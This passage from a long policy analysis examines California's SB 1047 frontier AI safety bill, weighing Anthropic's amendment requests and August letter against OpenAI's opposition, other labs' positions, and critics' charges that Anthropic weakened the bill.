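| Protect only employees who report false statements or failure to follow the SSP | Still protects warnings about any breach of the safety duties, or any model that poses an unreasonable risk | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors no longer need their own reporting channel, but still cannot silence or punish staff | Partly adopted |
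| Lower the expectation that others can replicate the tests | Companies record replicable details before release, not before training | Adopted |
| Remove the possible bar on external testing | Exempts reasonable evaluation from the duties that come before release | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removes them | Adopted |
| Remove the catch-all from critical harm and exclude military operations | Keeps the catch-all, and gives way only where the duties strictly conflict with a federal contract | Refused |
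| Publish a redacted SSP and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it | Requires both, but companies also send the redacted SSP to the Attorney General | Partly adopted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost | Adds a $10 million minimum to the existing computing threshold | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of weights with "full securing" | No longer names deletion as a remedy, but does not mention full securing | Partly adopted |
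| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Keeps 72 hours | Refused |

Some of these labels are debatable. The federal contract exception, for example, provides a small part of what Anthropic wanted for military work. Calvin did not mention the change on external testing, so the Assembly may have made it after Amodei's letter.

On a simple count, "halfway" was an accurate summary. Anthropic got eight of its fifteen requests, counting each partial concession as half. Of the six that Dempsey treated as major, the legislature adopted two, partly adopted two and refused two.

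The requests were not equally important, though. Dempsey had called liability after a catastrophe the core of Anthropic's proposal, and the main obstacles to it were early fines and the FMD. The legislature adopted the liability clause, ended early fines for developers and abolished the FMD. Two of the requests it refused, on cloud checks and incident reports, concerned matters Amodei later listed under "miscellaneous". If the requests are weighted by how much Anthropic seemed to care about them, it clearly got more than half of what it wanted.

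"Halfway" also leaves out changes that Anthropic had not requested. Earlier audits, binding audit rules and a wider ban on using dangerous models made the bill stricter, while removing the fines for lying about an SSP made it weaker than Anthropic's own version.

*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry. This is compatible with Amodei's "halfway", because a company can win on its main concerns and still lose on many smaller ones.

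Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers.

The new minimum cost for fine-tuning partly supports him. It was meant to protect people who adapt open-source models, and no agency could have removed it. But the bill would have counted someone who fine-tuned a model as a developer only if they passed both the computing threshold and the $10 million minimum. Reaching the computing threshold already cost about $30 million, so the minimum would have made no difference until computing became about three times cheaper.

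The $10 million figure may also have created a gap by accident. The original developer remained responsible for any "covered model derivative", which included a copy fine-tuned below the computing threshold at a cost of *more* than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $100,000 was not a derivative, although cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to remove a model's safeguards. SSPs still had to address modifications after training, so a court might have rejected the literal reading.

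### Amodei's letter to the governor

In a letter to Newsom dated 21 August, Amodei called the amended bill "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but immediately added that Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He thought companies like his could manage the burden and that the bill would largely exempt smaller ones.

He gave three main benefits. The first was that companies would have to write SSPs and be honest with the public about them. Some companies still had no SSP, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped any of them from making misleading statements about their plans or test results. Amodei called this requirement a major improvement with very little downside. He did not mention that the amended bill no longer let the state fine a developer for misleading the public unless harm or imminent risk had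 followed.

The second benefit was the liability clause that Dempsey had asked for. Amodei expected it to encourage companies to write SSPs that actually prevented catastrophes, and wanted the whole industry to have the same incentive.

The third was that the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, and not only in more powerful models. In July, Dempsey had argued that this science was too immature for early enforcement. Amodei repeated that argument but also treated the immaturity as a reason to have a law, since companies would have to identify foreseeable risks and plan for them.

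His first objection was that GovOps could use the auditors to make its guidance on SSPs binding in practice. The guidance itself was not binding, but GovOps's rules for auditors were, and auditors had to check compliance with every safety duty, including the vague duty of reasonable care. If GovOps had told auditors to judge reasonable care by its guidance, they would have reported any company that departed from it, and the Attorney General could have used those reports to seek an injunction.

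The bill's wording gave companies some protection against this. GovOps's rules had to concern the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process", which does not obviously include deciding how safe a model must be. Companies could also reject an auditor's recommendations. Amodei mainly objected to the ambiguity. He conceded that the arrangement would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement, and could produce clear standards and a good auditing industry if the state implemented it well.

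He also worried that the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any part of the bill before any harm had occurred. He acknowledged that this was much narrower than the early enforcement in the July text but still thought the state could overreach. He was right that the power was broad on paper, but he did not discuss the general rule on irreparable injury, which was the sponsors' answer.

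Finally, he said the legislature had not addressed the cloud customer checks, the short deadline for reporting incidents, or whistleblower protections that people might abuse. He was right about the first two. On whistleblowers, the legislature had refused to narrow the kinds of warning the bill protected, but it had relieved contractors of some of their duties, which he did not mention.

Amodei thought all these burdens would probably be manageable if the state was judicious. He asked the state to focus on catastrophic risks if the bill became law, and not to use it for unrelated purposes.

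### The forecasts and the three essential elements

Amodei gave timeframes for the danger and for stricter regulation, both of which Dempsey had left vague in July. He wrote that Anthropic's work with experts in biodefence and cybersecurity showed a trend towards serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". He also wrote that a law prescribing what companies must do could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", as it does for aircraft and cars.

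Amodei estimated how soon each might happen without predicting that it would, and he did not explain how he arrived at either range. Together, the ranges imply that serious misuse could have begun a year before anyone knew enough to write detailed rules against it.

Amodei called this the key dilemma of AI regulation. Rapid progress made regulation urgent, but it also meant that methods of reducing risk were still changing. His answer was regulation that could adapt, for example by using third-party auditors, giving companies incentives without telling them what to do, or requiring a safety process without prescribing its content. Although the audit provisions were his first objection to SB 1047, he evidently objected more to the state's control over the auditors than to auditing itself.

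He also thought California should consider acting because he doubted that Congress would act in time, even though the federal government might in theory be the best place to handle national security risks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that OpenAI, in a letter to Wiener dated the same day, preferred "a federally-driven set of AI policies".

Amodei then named three elements that he considered essential to any law on frontier AI:

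1. **Transparent safety practices.** Companies already had detailed plans, but the public and lawmakers could not check whether they followed them or what their tests had found.
2. **Incentives to make the plans effective.** With transparency alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. Lawmakers could add stronger incentives through liability, through private regulators with a reason to prevent catastrophes, or by regulating insurance.
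3. **As little collateral damage as possible.** This was the political argument that Amodei later made in the Lex Fridman interview, that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit the whole effort.

In his second element, he acknowledged the problem with the two-page SSP, but he still preferred to address it with incentives rather than a regulator.

On the third requirement, Amodei thought SB 1047 had drawn so much opposition partly because its proponents had underrated collateral damage "until very late in the process". This was an odd thing to tell a governor under pressure to veto the bill, because it gave him a criticism of the bill's history as well as its text. Amodei never wrote that SB 1047 met all three requirements. The August text clearly addressed the first two at least partly, and most of his remaining objections came under the third.

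### Whether Anthropic supported the bill

Amodei assessed the bill favourably but never asked Newsom to sign it. He wrote that he hoped to inform the governor's decision, and offered his general views on regulation "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted", including for laws that California might pass "instead" of it. Newsom could have cited the letter whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

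Critics later pointed to the letter's subject line, which read only "RE: SB 1047 (Wiener)". California advocacy groups recommend putting "support" or "oppose" in the subject line of letters to the governor, apparently because they think his staff sort letters that way. This is not an official rule, and an adviser who read the first page would have learned Anthropic's view.

Still, Anthropic had stated a position in the subject line of its July letter, and other organisations were just as plain about theirs. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024), a notice to legislators from the Chamber and its allies, began by saying that they "STRONGLY OPPOSE" the bill. Anthropic's lobbyists could easily have added one word to the August letter to state a position, so the omission was probably deliberate.

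Leaving it out did not break any promise, because the legislature had refused several of the changes on which Anthropic's support depended.

Press reports differed on whether the letter amounted to support for the bill. In *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, Nidumolu kept to Amodei's wording for Reuters and did not report that Anthropic supported the bill. Campus Technology was less careful, presenting the assessment as support in the headline of *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), although the article also quoted Amodei's doubts. Anthropic could easily have endorsed the bill when asked for comment around the time of the Assembly vote, but it only pointed to the letter, according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

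Wiener was describing his amendments, not Anthropic's position, when he spoke of the company's "core concerns," so his remarks do not settle the matter. The Assembly's analysis for the floor vote is unlikely to settle it either, because legislative staff probably finished it too early to consider Amodei's letter. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists the analysis under 21 August, the date on the letter.

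Anthropic took a clearer position the following year, when it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded the company as a supporter of that bill. By that standard, Anthropic did not formally support SB 1047. It told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm, stated its doubts, and left him to decide whether that was a reason to sign.

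## OpenAI's opposition and the positions of other AI companies

On 21 August, the date on Amodei's letter to Newsom, OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, put "OPPOSE" in the subject line and sent copies to Newsom, the leader of the Senate and the members of the Assembly. He did not ask for any amendments (OpenAI, 2024).

### Kwon's case for federal regulation

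Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely. His objection was to California regulating it.

Kwon's best argument was that the people who know most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work for the federal government. He named the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, and the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for AI testing, among others. These agencies could also deal with other countries in a crisis. He didn't give an example, but if the Attorney General had tried to prove in court that a company's tests for nuclear risks were too weak, the state's lawyers might not have been able to find out whether they were right, because much of the knowledge needed to judge those tests is classified.

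Kwon added that such experts are scarce, and argued that if states hired them too, federal agencies would have fewer and everyone's policy would be worse. This argument fit the July text better than the version he was opposing. The legislature had already dropped the FMD from that version, leaving a nine-member board, some GovOps staff and any experts the Attorney General consulted. The yearly audits would probably have employed more specialists than the state, but Kwon did not mention them. He also wrote as if the board would help enforce the bill, when its job was to approve GovOps's regulations and guidance.

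Kwon also warned about a "patchwork of state laws." A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if ten states had different rules on testing and audits, it would have to satisfy all of them, and the strictest rule on each point would in effect apply nationwide. Kwon thought a single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China and lead the development of global standards. He added that decisions about open-source models overlap with export controls and investment rules, which he thought federal authorities should manage. These are reasonable concerns about where state regulation might lead, but he did not name any state law that conflicted with SB 1047.

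Finally, Kwon predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He gave no estimate and relied on Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She had warned in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Her only concrete example of a company withholding a product was Meta in Europe.

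### Wiener's claim that the letter criticised nothing

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He concluded that OpenAI seemed to accept the core provisions, on safety evaluations and shutdown, as "reasonable and implementable".

Taken literally, his claim was wrong, because Kwon objected to the state enforcing SSPs on weapons risks, and SSPs were the centre of the bill. Kwon's silence about the other provisions did not mean that he accepted them, since someone who thinks a state should not regulate frontier models at all has no need to object to each clause.

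But Wiener was right that Kwon had not called any of the bill's duties vague, expensive or impossible. Kwon wrote nothing about the computing thresholds, reasonable care, shutdown, audits or the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, though other critics had attacked several of them. His objections would have applied to any California law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so no amendment could have met them. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, so OpenAI had had time to suggest changes.

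Wiener's reply on national security only partly addressed Kwon's argument. Kwon had asked who should judge the risks, and Wiener replied that testing for them could only make the country safer. He cited the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Their support does not prove that state lawyers could evaluate a bioweapons test, but Weber had a stronger reason for welcoming the bill. In The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*, he worries that adversaries could steal a powerful system from a leading lab. A company does not need classified knowledge to protect its model's weights from thieves, so Kwon's argument about expertise hardly applies to that part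 of the bill.

Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument". The bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so moving the head office to Texas would not have exempted a company. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and had been wrong. These points answered the threat to move, but not Lofgren's other warning, that a company might stay in California and not release its models there. A company that did so would have given up its customers in the country's most populous state.

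Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but it had not acted and he doubted that it would. Kwon had compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. The privacy law was a good precedent here too, because California had not waited for Congress to protect people's data online. Wiener also mentions net neutrality as an area where the state led (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

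### What OpenAI supported in Washington

Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI backed. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the US AI Safety Institute congressional support, the CREATE AI Act would have widened access to AI research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would have addressed training for workers and students. As he described them, none would have required a company to test a model, write a safety and security protocol, or protect an employee who reported a danger.

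He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, several international declarations, and the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other labs had made to the White House in July 2023. Near the end of the letter, he wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he said included the commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and the commitments came first, as he had explained earlier in the letter. An executive order is also a weak substitute for a law because the next president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025.

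Kwon did not propose that Congress pass something like SB 1047, with the same SSPs and audits under a federal regulator, though that would have answered all his objections about jurisdiction and kept the bill's safety requirements. He thought states could usefully work on bias in hiring, deepfakes, and building data centres and power plants, none of which would have addressed catastrophic risks.

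### Two former employees answer

The next day, two people who had resigned from OpenAI, William Saunders of its technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of its policy staff, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Some copies of their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) are dated 22 August, while the sponsors' copy, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), is dated 23 August. The signatures and arguments are the same.

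Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they had left because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, and were "disappointed but not surprised" that it opposed the bill. They accused the company of:

- making departing staff give up the right to criticise it or lose millions of dollars in equity
- releasing GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures
- claiming strict security controls despite a major breach
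- firing a colleague partly for raising concerns about security

They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but said that was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

These are allegations by two critics, who linked to press reports for most of them. The India allegation is the most relevant to SB 1047 because it describes a company that did not follow its own safety procedure. If GPT-4 had been a covered model, the bill's August text would have allowed an injunction, but a fine only if there was harm or an imminent risk. Saunders and Kokotajlo reported this limit accurately.

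The bill would have only partly solved the problem with the exit agreements. It protected staff who warned state officials, but not people who criticised their employer in public, as the two men were doing. They counted this limit in the bill's favour because it protected companies' intellectual property.

They answered the patchwork argument better than Wiener did. If Congress ever passed a law on frontier AI, it could override California's, so the state did not have to wait. They also pointed out that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in its commitments to the White House and at the Seoul summit. The main difference was that SB 1047 would have made companies show the public that they were keeping those promises. In response to OpenAI's threat to leave, they recalled that it had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left.

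Some of their other points were weaker. They wrote that Congress had "explicitly" refused to pass meaningful AI regulation, but linked to a news report about one politician, Steve Scalise, then the second-ranking Republican in the House. They also suggested that OpenAI was acting in bad faith because Altman had called for regulation and now opposed it. But Altman had made that call to Congress, and wanting a federal law is consistent with opposing a state one. OpenAI's support for three bills that would not have regulated it is harder to reconcile with wanting a federal law.

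OpenAI responded that the two had misrepresented its position, according to TechCrunch's *Disappointed but not surprised*. It repeated that rules on frontier AI safety belonged at the federal level.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Meta objected in June, two months before OpenAI did, when its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman shared the goal of safe development but thought the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The letter was the first time Meta had spoken out on a state's AI regulation, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter.

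Sherman's complaint about standards resembles Dempsey's, but Dempsey was willing to accept liability for poor precautions. Sherman objected to liability itself, because it would cover situations that developers were not equipped to prevent. He had particular reason to worry because Meta published the weights of its Llama models and could not control what people did with them afterwards. Sherman thought the risk of liability would discourage companies from keeping their technology open.

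Supporters could answer that Meta would still have decided whether to publish, and that it should consider what other people might do with the model before doing so. But if nobody could predict that reliably, a cautious company's lawyers might have advised it not to publish. The August amendments eased the first problem Sherman raised more than the second. Courts could have compared Meta's SSP with its competitors' before official standards existed, but Meta would still have been responsible for many modified copies of its models.

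Meta was also one of the 16 companies that had promised in Seoul, a month before Sherman's letter, to publish a safety plan. A company can keep such a promise in good faith and still oppose legal liability for it, but the promise makes it harder to claim that nobody knows what a plan should contain.

Google also opposed the bill. *Big Tech and the little guy* attributes the company's letter on the bill to Alice Friend, and Astral Codex Ten lists Google with OpenAI and Meta as opponents.

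xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is usually counted as a supporter because Musk himself backed the bill. His support appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter* (2024), which describes him only as Tesla's chief executive. The sponsors listed him as someone who had praised the bill, separately from the companies that supported it. His support was valuable to them because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of Democrats hostile to progress, and nobody could say that of Musk. It was not entirely independent, since Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, was also xAI's safety adviser.

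The sponsors listed a few start-ups as supporters, including Magic. Like Magic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety policies, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, which would have made such policies mandatory.

Alexander enjoyed this split because many opponents had called SB 1047 a plot by the big AI companies to keep out smaller rivals. That was hard to believe, at least of the largest companies, when OpenAI, Meta and Google were all lobbying against the bill.

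### The staff who disagreed with their employers

On 9 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of several labs published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Los Angeles Times wrote "more than 100", and the sponsors later claimed "120+". The total may have grown as more people signed.

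The signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. They also called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. This contradicted Sherman more directly than it did Kwon, who had never said the tests were impossible. The signers' view carried some weight because people who had worked at the labs were well placed to know what the labs could do.

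Signing was riskier for some people than for others. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known signer, had left Google and had already endorsed the bill. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control systems smarter than people, had moved to Anthropic. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose founder supported the bill. The signers who took a risk still worked at companies that opposed it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 19 signers at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, about a third of the total. These companies employed thousands of people, so the statement shows that some informed staff disagreed with their employers, but not what most staff thought.

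### OpenAI's and Anthropic's August letters compared

Kwon and Amodei wrote about the bill on the same day. Both thought the federal government should, in principle, set at least some of these rules, but they disagreed about nearly everything that followed from that.

| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Gives no timeframe for catastrophic risks | Expects that serious misuse could come in as little as one to three years |
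| State or federal | Only the federal government should regulate frontier models | Federal action may be best in theory, but Congress will probably not act in time |
| The bill's text | Objects to state enforcement of SSPs on weapons risks, and requests no changes | Weighs the main provisions, with specific objections to audits, injunctions, cloud checks and reporting deadlines |
| Acceptable alternatives | Federal policy, including three bills with no safety duties for developers | Any law with transparent safety plans, incentives to make them effective, and little collateral damage |
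| Verdict | Opposes | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs, without a formal endorsement |

The first difference is the most important. Kwon's advice to wait for Congress is sensible if catastrophic misuse is ten years away and Congress is likely to act in five. If Amodei's estimate was right, waiting could have meant having no binding rules when the danger arrived. Kwon accepted that the risks were serious enough to need the National Security Council, but he never estimated when they might arrive or when Congress might act. Amodei could not prove his estimate, but he gave it to Newsom, who could weigh it.

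Anthropic's alternative also committed the company to more than OpenAI's did. Amodei's three conditions could apply to a state or federal law, so anyone could later check whether Anthropic supported a bill that met them. Kwon's main condition was that the federal government make the rules, which left their content largely open. OpenAI could therefore have objected to a strict federal bill without contradicting Kwon's letter.

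Saunders and Kokotajlo thought Anthropic had behaved better than OpenAI by asking for specific changes to the bill, though they disagreed with some of them. They quoted Amodei's view that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden", which was useful to supporters because it came from a company that would have had to comply.

OpenAI's position was clear from Kwon's subject line, but Anthropic's was easier to misread. The day after both companies wrote, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents.

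## The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill, and the replies

Anthropic's founders had defended building frontier models partly by saying that governments would listen to a careful lab when writing laws. The company's July letter on SB 1047 dismayed many people who had accepted that argument. On forums used by rationalists and effective altruists, one participant thought the letter undercut Anthropic's whole reason to exist, which was to gain a say in policymaking and use it to push for safer policies. This person had heard no defence of the letter from anyone in AI safety and asked for the strongest one. Another replied that the letter was not a new betrayal, because Anthropic's leaders had already publicly opposed strong regulation.

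In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, an article for The Nation, Lovely (2024) quoted Vox's report that Anthropic's letter was "a major disappointment to safety-focused groups". He also quoted a researcher at an unnamed top AI company, who said that colleagues working on safety seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Yet Lovely thought Anthropic had come closer to supporting the bill than any other major company.

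By November 2025, some critics were accusing Anthropic's leaders of sabotaging the bill in private. They made five separate charges, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

- Anthropic's amendments removed the bill's power to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone can check this against the July letter.
- Anthropic proposed changes on so many subjects in order to give every committee another chance to stop the bill. This is a named critic's reading of the company's motives.
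- Anthropic tried to kill the bill. The evidence comes mostly from people whom the critics have not named.
- Only pressure from its own staff made Anthropic soften its position. This also depends on unnamed people.
- Anthropic was protecting its investors, especially Amazon. This is an inference from investments that nobody disputes.

### The power to prevent a catastrophe

The charge about prevention is mostly correct. As the example of the two-page SSP showed, Anthropic's proposal would have stopped the state from acting on a hopeless plan unless a catastrophe was imminent, as long as the company published the plan, followed it and described it honestly. Critics thought this gave up the main point of the bill, because a court can't undo some disasters.

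An early analysis that circulated among rationalists in July 2024 assessed the amendments one by one and was more mixed than later criticism. The writer saw the power to sue over a bad plan as the bill's main means of preventing harm, but acknowledged that the state could also use it to impose pointless costs. The writer was unsure whether the July text would do more good than harm, and expected Anthropic's version to have less effect either way. If the risk of disaster was high enough, the writer preferred to take a chance on the Frontier Model Division.

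The same analysis made some more specific objections:

- **Judging the plans.** Anthropic wanted a court to weigh the quality of an SSP after a catastrophe. Companies might find it harder to capture the courts than a small agency, but judges would know no more about AI than the FMD's staff, and probably less.
- **Whistleblowers.** A large company will probably employ somebody who misjudges a safe model, but the state could limit the damage from mistaken warnings without narrowing the protection as Anthropic wanted.
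- **Replicable tests.** A company that cannot describe a test precisely enough for others to repeat it may not be able to run the test reliably either.

The last objection answers only half of Dempsey's complaint, because he also said that companies could not describe every test before a long training run.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, told Vox in August 2024 that Anthropic was trying to gut the proposed regulator and delay enforcement until after a catastrophe. He said this was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States.

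The comparison with drug regulation exaggerates what the July text would have done. The Frontier Model Division would not have approved or rejected models, and companies would have designed their own tests. A closer comparison would be a law that made drug companies plan and run their own trials and let the state sue them if the plans were badly inadequate. But Tegmark was right that the FDA judges a company's evidence before patients take the drug, and Anthropic did not want the state to judge companies' safety plans at that stage. Anthropic replied that AI had no agreed testing methods like those for medicines.

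Other critics compared Anthropic's approach to ignoring a reckless driver until there is a crash. That comparison is harder for Anthropic to answer, because courts punish reckless drivers who hit nobody, even though no rulebook lists every way of driving recklessly. Courts can do this because judges and jurors know what ordinary driving looks like, but few of them know what an ordinary test for bioweapons risk looks like. A court could still recognise that a two-page plan that never mentions biological weapons is reckless, but it would struggle to choose between two competent plans.

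Anthropic had also doubted that a state agency could give good advice. Critics replied that the FMD's guidance would only have added to companies' precautions, because a company that knew of a better one could have taken that too. One critic guessed that the FMD would be worth having even with only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of giving useful guidance, but admitted not having done the calculation. The critics' argument leaves out the FMD's power to draft jury instructions, which might have turned its advice into a minimum standard. It also gives little weight to the time a company's few safety specialists would have spent on useless advice.

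Critics pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute as proof that governments can hire people who have built frontier models. The institute is proof of that, but a national government with a large budget set it up, and it tests models without the power to punish companies, so it doesn't show that California could have staffed an enforcement agency equally well.

Like Anthropic, people who wanted no bill at all argued that the science was immature. Lovely reports that Zoe Lofgren, the congresswoman whose warnings OpenAI had cited, called the bill premature because AI safety science was "still in its infancy". An industry lobbyist made the same point to him by contrasting AI with airlines, which have established best practices. Anthropic still wanted compulsory SSPs and liability, but a legislator who heard the argument from both sides might not have noticed the difference.

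### Where critics misread the July letter

Some later critics described Anthropic's July letter as much more hostile to regulation than it was. The table compares their claims with what Dempsey asked for in the letter.

| Critics' claim | Dempsey's request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic opposed any requirement to write an SSP | Companies "should be required to establish and publish an SSP" | False |
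| It opposed all pre-harm enforcement | Keep it for a missing, unpublished or ignored SSP, for materially false statements about one, and for imminent catastrophic risk | False, but the state could not have acted on a poor plan alone |
| It opposed checks on whether companies followed their own SSPs | Let the state sue a company that fails to implement its SSP | False, but the state could not have sued a company just for skipping its yearly audit |
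| It wanted to remove the whistleblower protections | Limit them to reports of false statements and breaches of the SSP, and drop the rules for contractors | Exaggerated |

The error about SSPs seems to come from a passage in which Dempsey complained that the bill required companies to write SSPs "that meet certain standards". He objected to the standards and the penalties, and on the next page he proposed that the law require companies to write the plans. The error about enforcement is easier to understand, since critics tended to quote Dempsey's advice to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" without the exceptions.

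These mistakes matter because the critics who made them were accusing Anthropic of misleading people. But the more careful criticism still holds. Anthropic asked for a law that requires a plan but leaves its quality to the company, which is much weaker than a law that requires a good plan.

Critics also disputed Amodei's claim that the August text was halfway between the July text and Anthropic's proposal. One of them counted nine requests, of which the legislature granted five, partly granted three and refused only the longer deadline for incident reports. But the legislature also refused to delete the cloud customer checks, to narrow the subject of protected whistleblowing and to drop the catch-all from the definition of critical harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly supported the bill, had a stronger case when he told Anthropic that it had got most of what it wanted (Mowshowitz,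 in *AI #78*). His claim is fair if the Frontier Model Division and early fines matter more than incident deadlines.

Wiener took a milder view than the forums did. He told Lovely that he appreciated Anthropic's detailed feedback and that his team was positive about the "bulk" of its proposals, but he was reluctant to fully embrace the move away from pre-harm enforcement. He had reason to be polite while negotiating with the company, but he agreed with the critics about the most important amendment and evidently did not think the others were sabotage.

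### Whether the amendments reopened the bill in every committee

Tegmark also accused Anthropic of "a cynical procedural move". He told Vox that its amendments touched on the business of every committee in the legislature, which would give each another chance to kill the bill. He called this a Big Tech tactic.

The idea is plausible in general. A legislature can send a heavily amended bill back to a committee that already approved it, and the more subjects the amendments cover, the more committees can claim an interest. Anthropic's requests covered the courts, employment law, cloud computing and the structure of state government. One forum participant thought the charge was worth looking into and would be serious if true.

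However, the bill never went back to a policy committee. FastDemocracy's copy of the legislative record shows that both Assembly policy committees had approved it by 2 July, three weeks before Dempsey wrote. Only the Appropriations Committee remained, and from there the bill went only to votes of the full Assembly and Senate. It was on Newsom's desk by the time the computer scientist Scott Aaronson endorsed it in a blog post, *In Support of SB 1047*.

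Dempsey's letter called the Appropriations Committee "the final committee", so he evidently did not expect the bill to go to another one, though others at Anthropic may have hoped for more hearings. Many of his requests also shortened the bill, and removing the proposed new agency gave a committee concerned with costs one less reason to hold it.

In the reply that Vox printed, Anthropic's spokesperson said that the current version of the bill could blunt America's competitive edge in AI, and that the company wanted to refocus it on frontier safety and avoid approaches too rigid for a fast-changing technology. That explains the content of the amendments but does not address the procedural charge. It was a poor answer to Tegmark, when the company could have pointed out that only one committee was left.

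### Whether Anthropic tried to kill the bill

The most serious charge is that Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047 while giving its staff and the AI safety community the impression that it cautiously supported the bill. The fullest version appeared in November 2025, in a long case against trusting Anthropic. The critic who wrote it relied on people familiar with the lobbying, kept them anonymous for their protection, and reported seeing supporting documents in some instances. The only public example of an attempt to kill the bill was the accusation about committees, which the legislative record does not support.

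An Anthropic employee who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly. The employee said it was false that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill, and called the claim that it had lobbied to water the bill down "complicated". According to the employee, Anthropic was trying to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. The employee also mentioned private information that conflicted with the critic's, and accused some of the critic's sources of having lied about Anthropic before. Neither side's information is public, so outsiders can only weigh the critic's unnamed sources against the word of an employee with an interest in the dispute.

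The public documents fit an attempt to weaken the bill much better than an attempt to kill it. Dempsey refused to support the July text, but he didn't ask Wicks to hold the bill in committee, and he promised to support a narrower version. A month later, the legislature had refused several of his requests, and a hostile letter might have helped defeat the bill. Amodei instead told Newsom in Anthropic's August letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

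The amendments also did not weaken the bill politically, as far as its opponents' letters show. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, acknowledging that the changes had made the bill better, more flexible and clearer. They still thought that it had "substantial problems", but the amendments did not give them a new argument against it.

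Lovely points out that Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, belonged to TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 1047. This public evidence is harder to explain away than the critics' other arguments. Members of a trade association do not necessarily agree with everything it does, and Anthropic's own letters took a different position from TechNet's. But its membership lent some weight to a group lobbying to defeat the bill while Anthropic was offering conditional support.

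Private lobbying might also have been harsher than the letters. One forum participant had heard from a few people in Washington and the European Union that Anthropic and other companies opposed regulation more firmly in private than in public. The participant had asked for an on-the-record account with the date and content of a particular meeting, but everyone declined. Several independent accounts would be some reason for suspicion, but outsiders can't tell whether these were independent. They also aren't direct evidence about lobbying in Sacramento.

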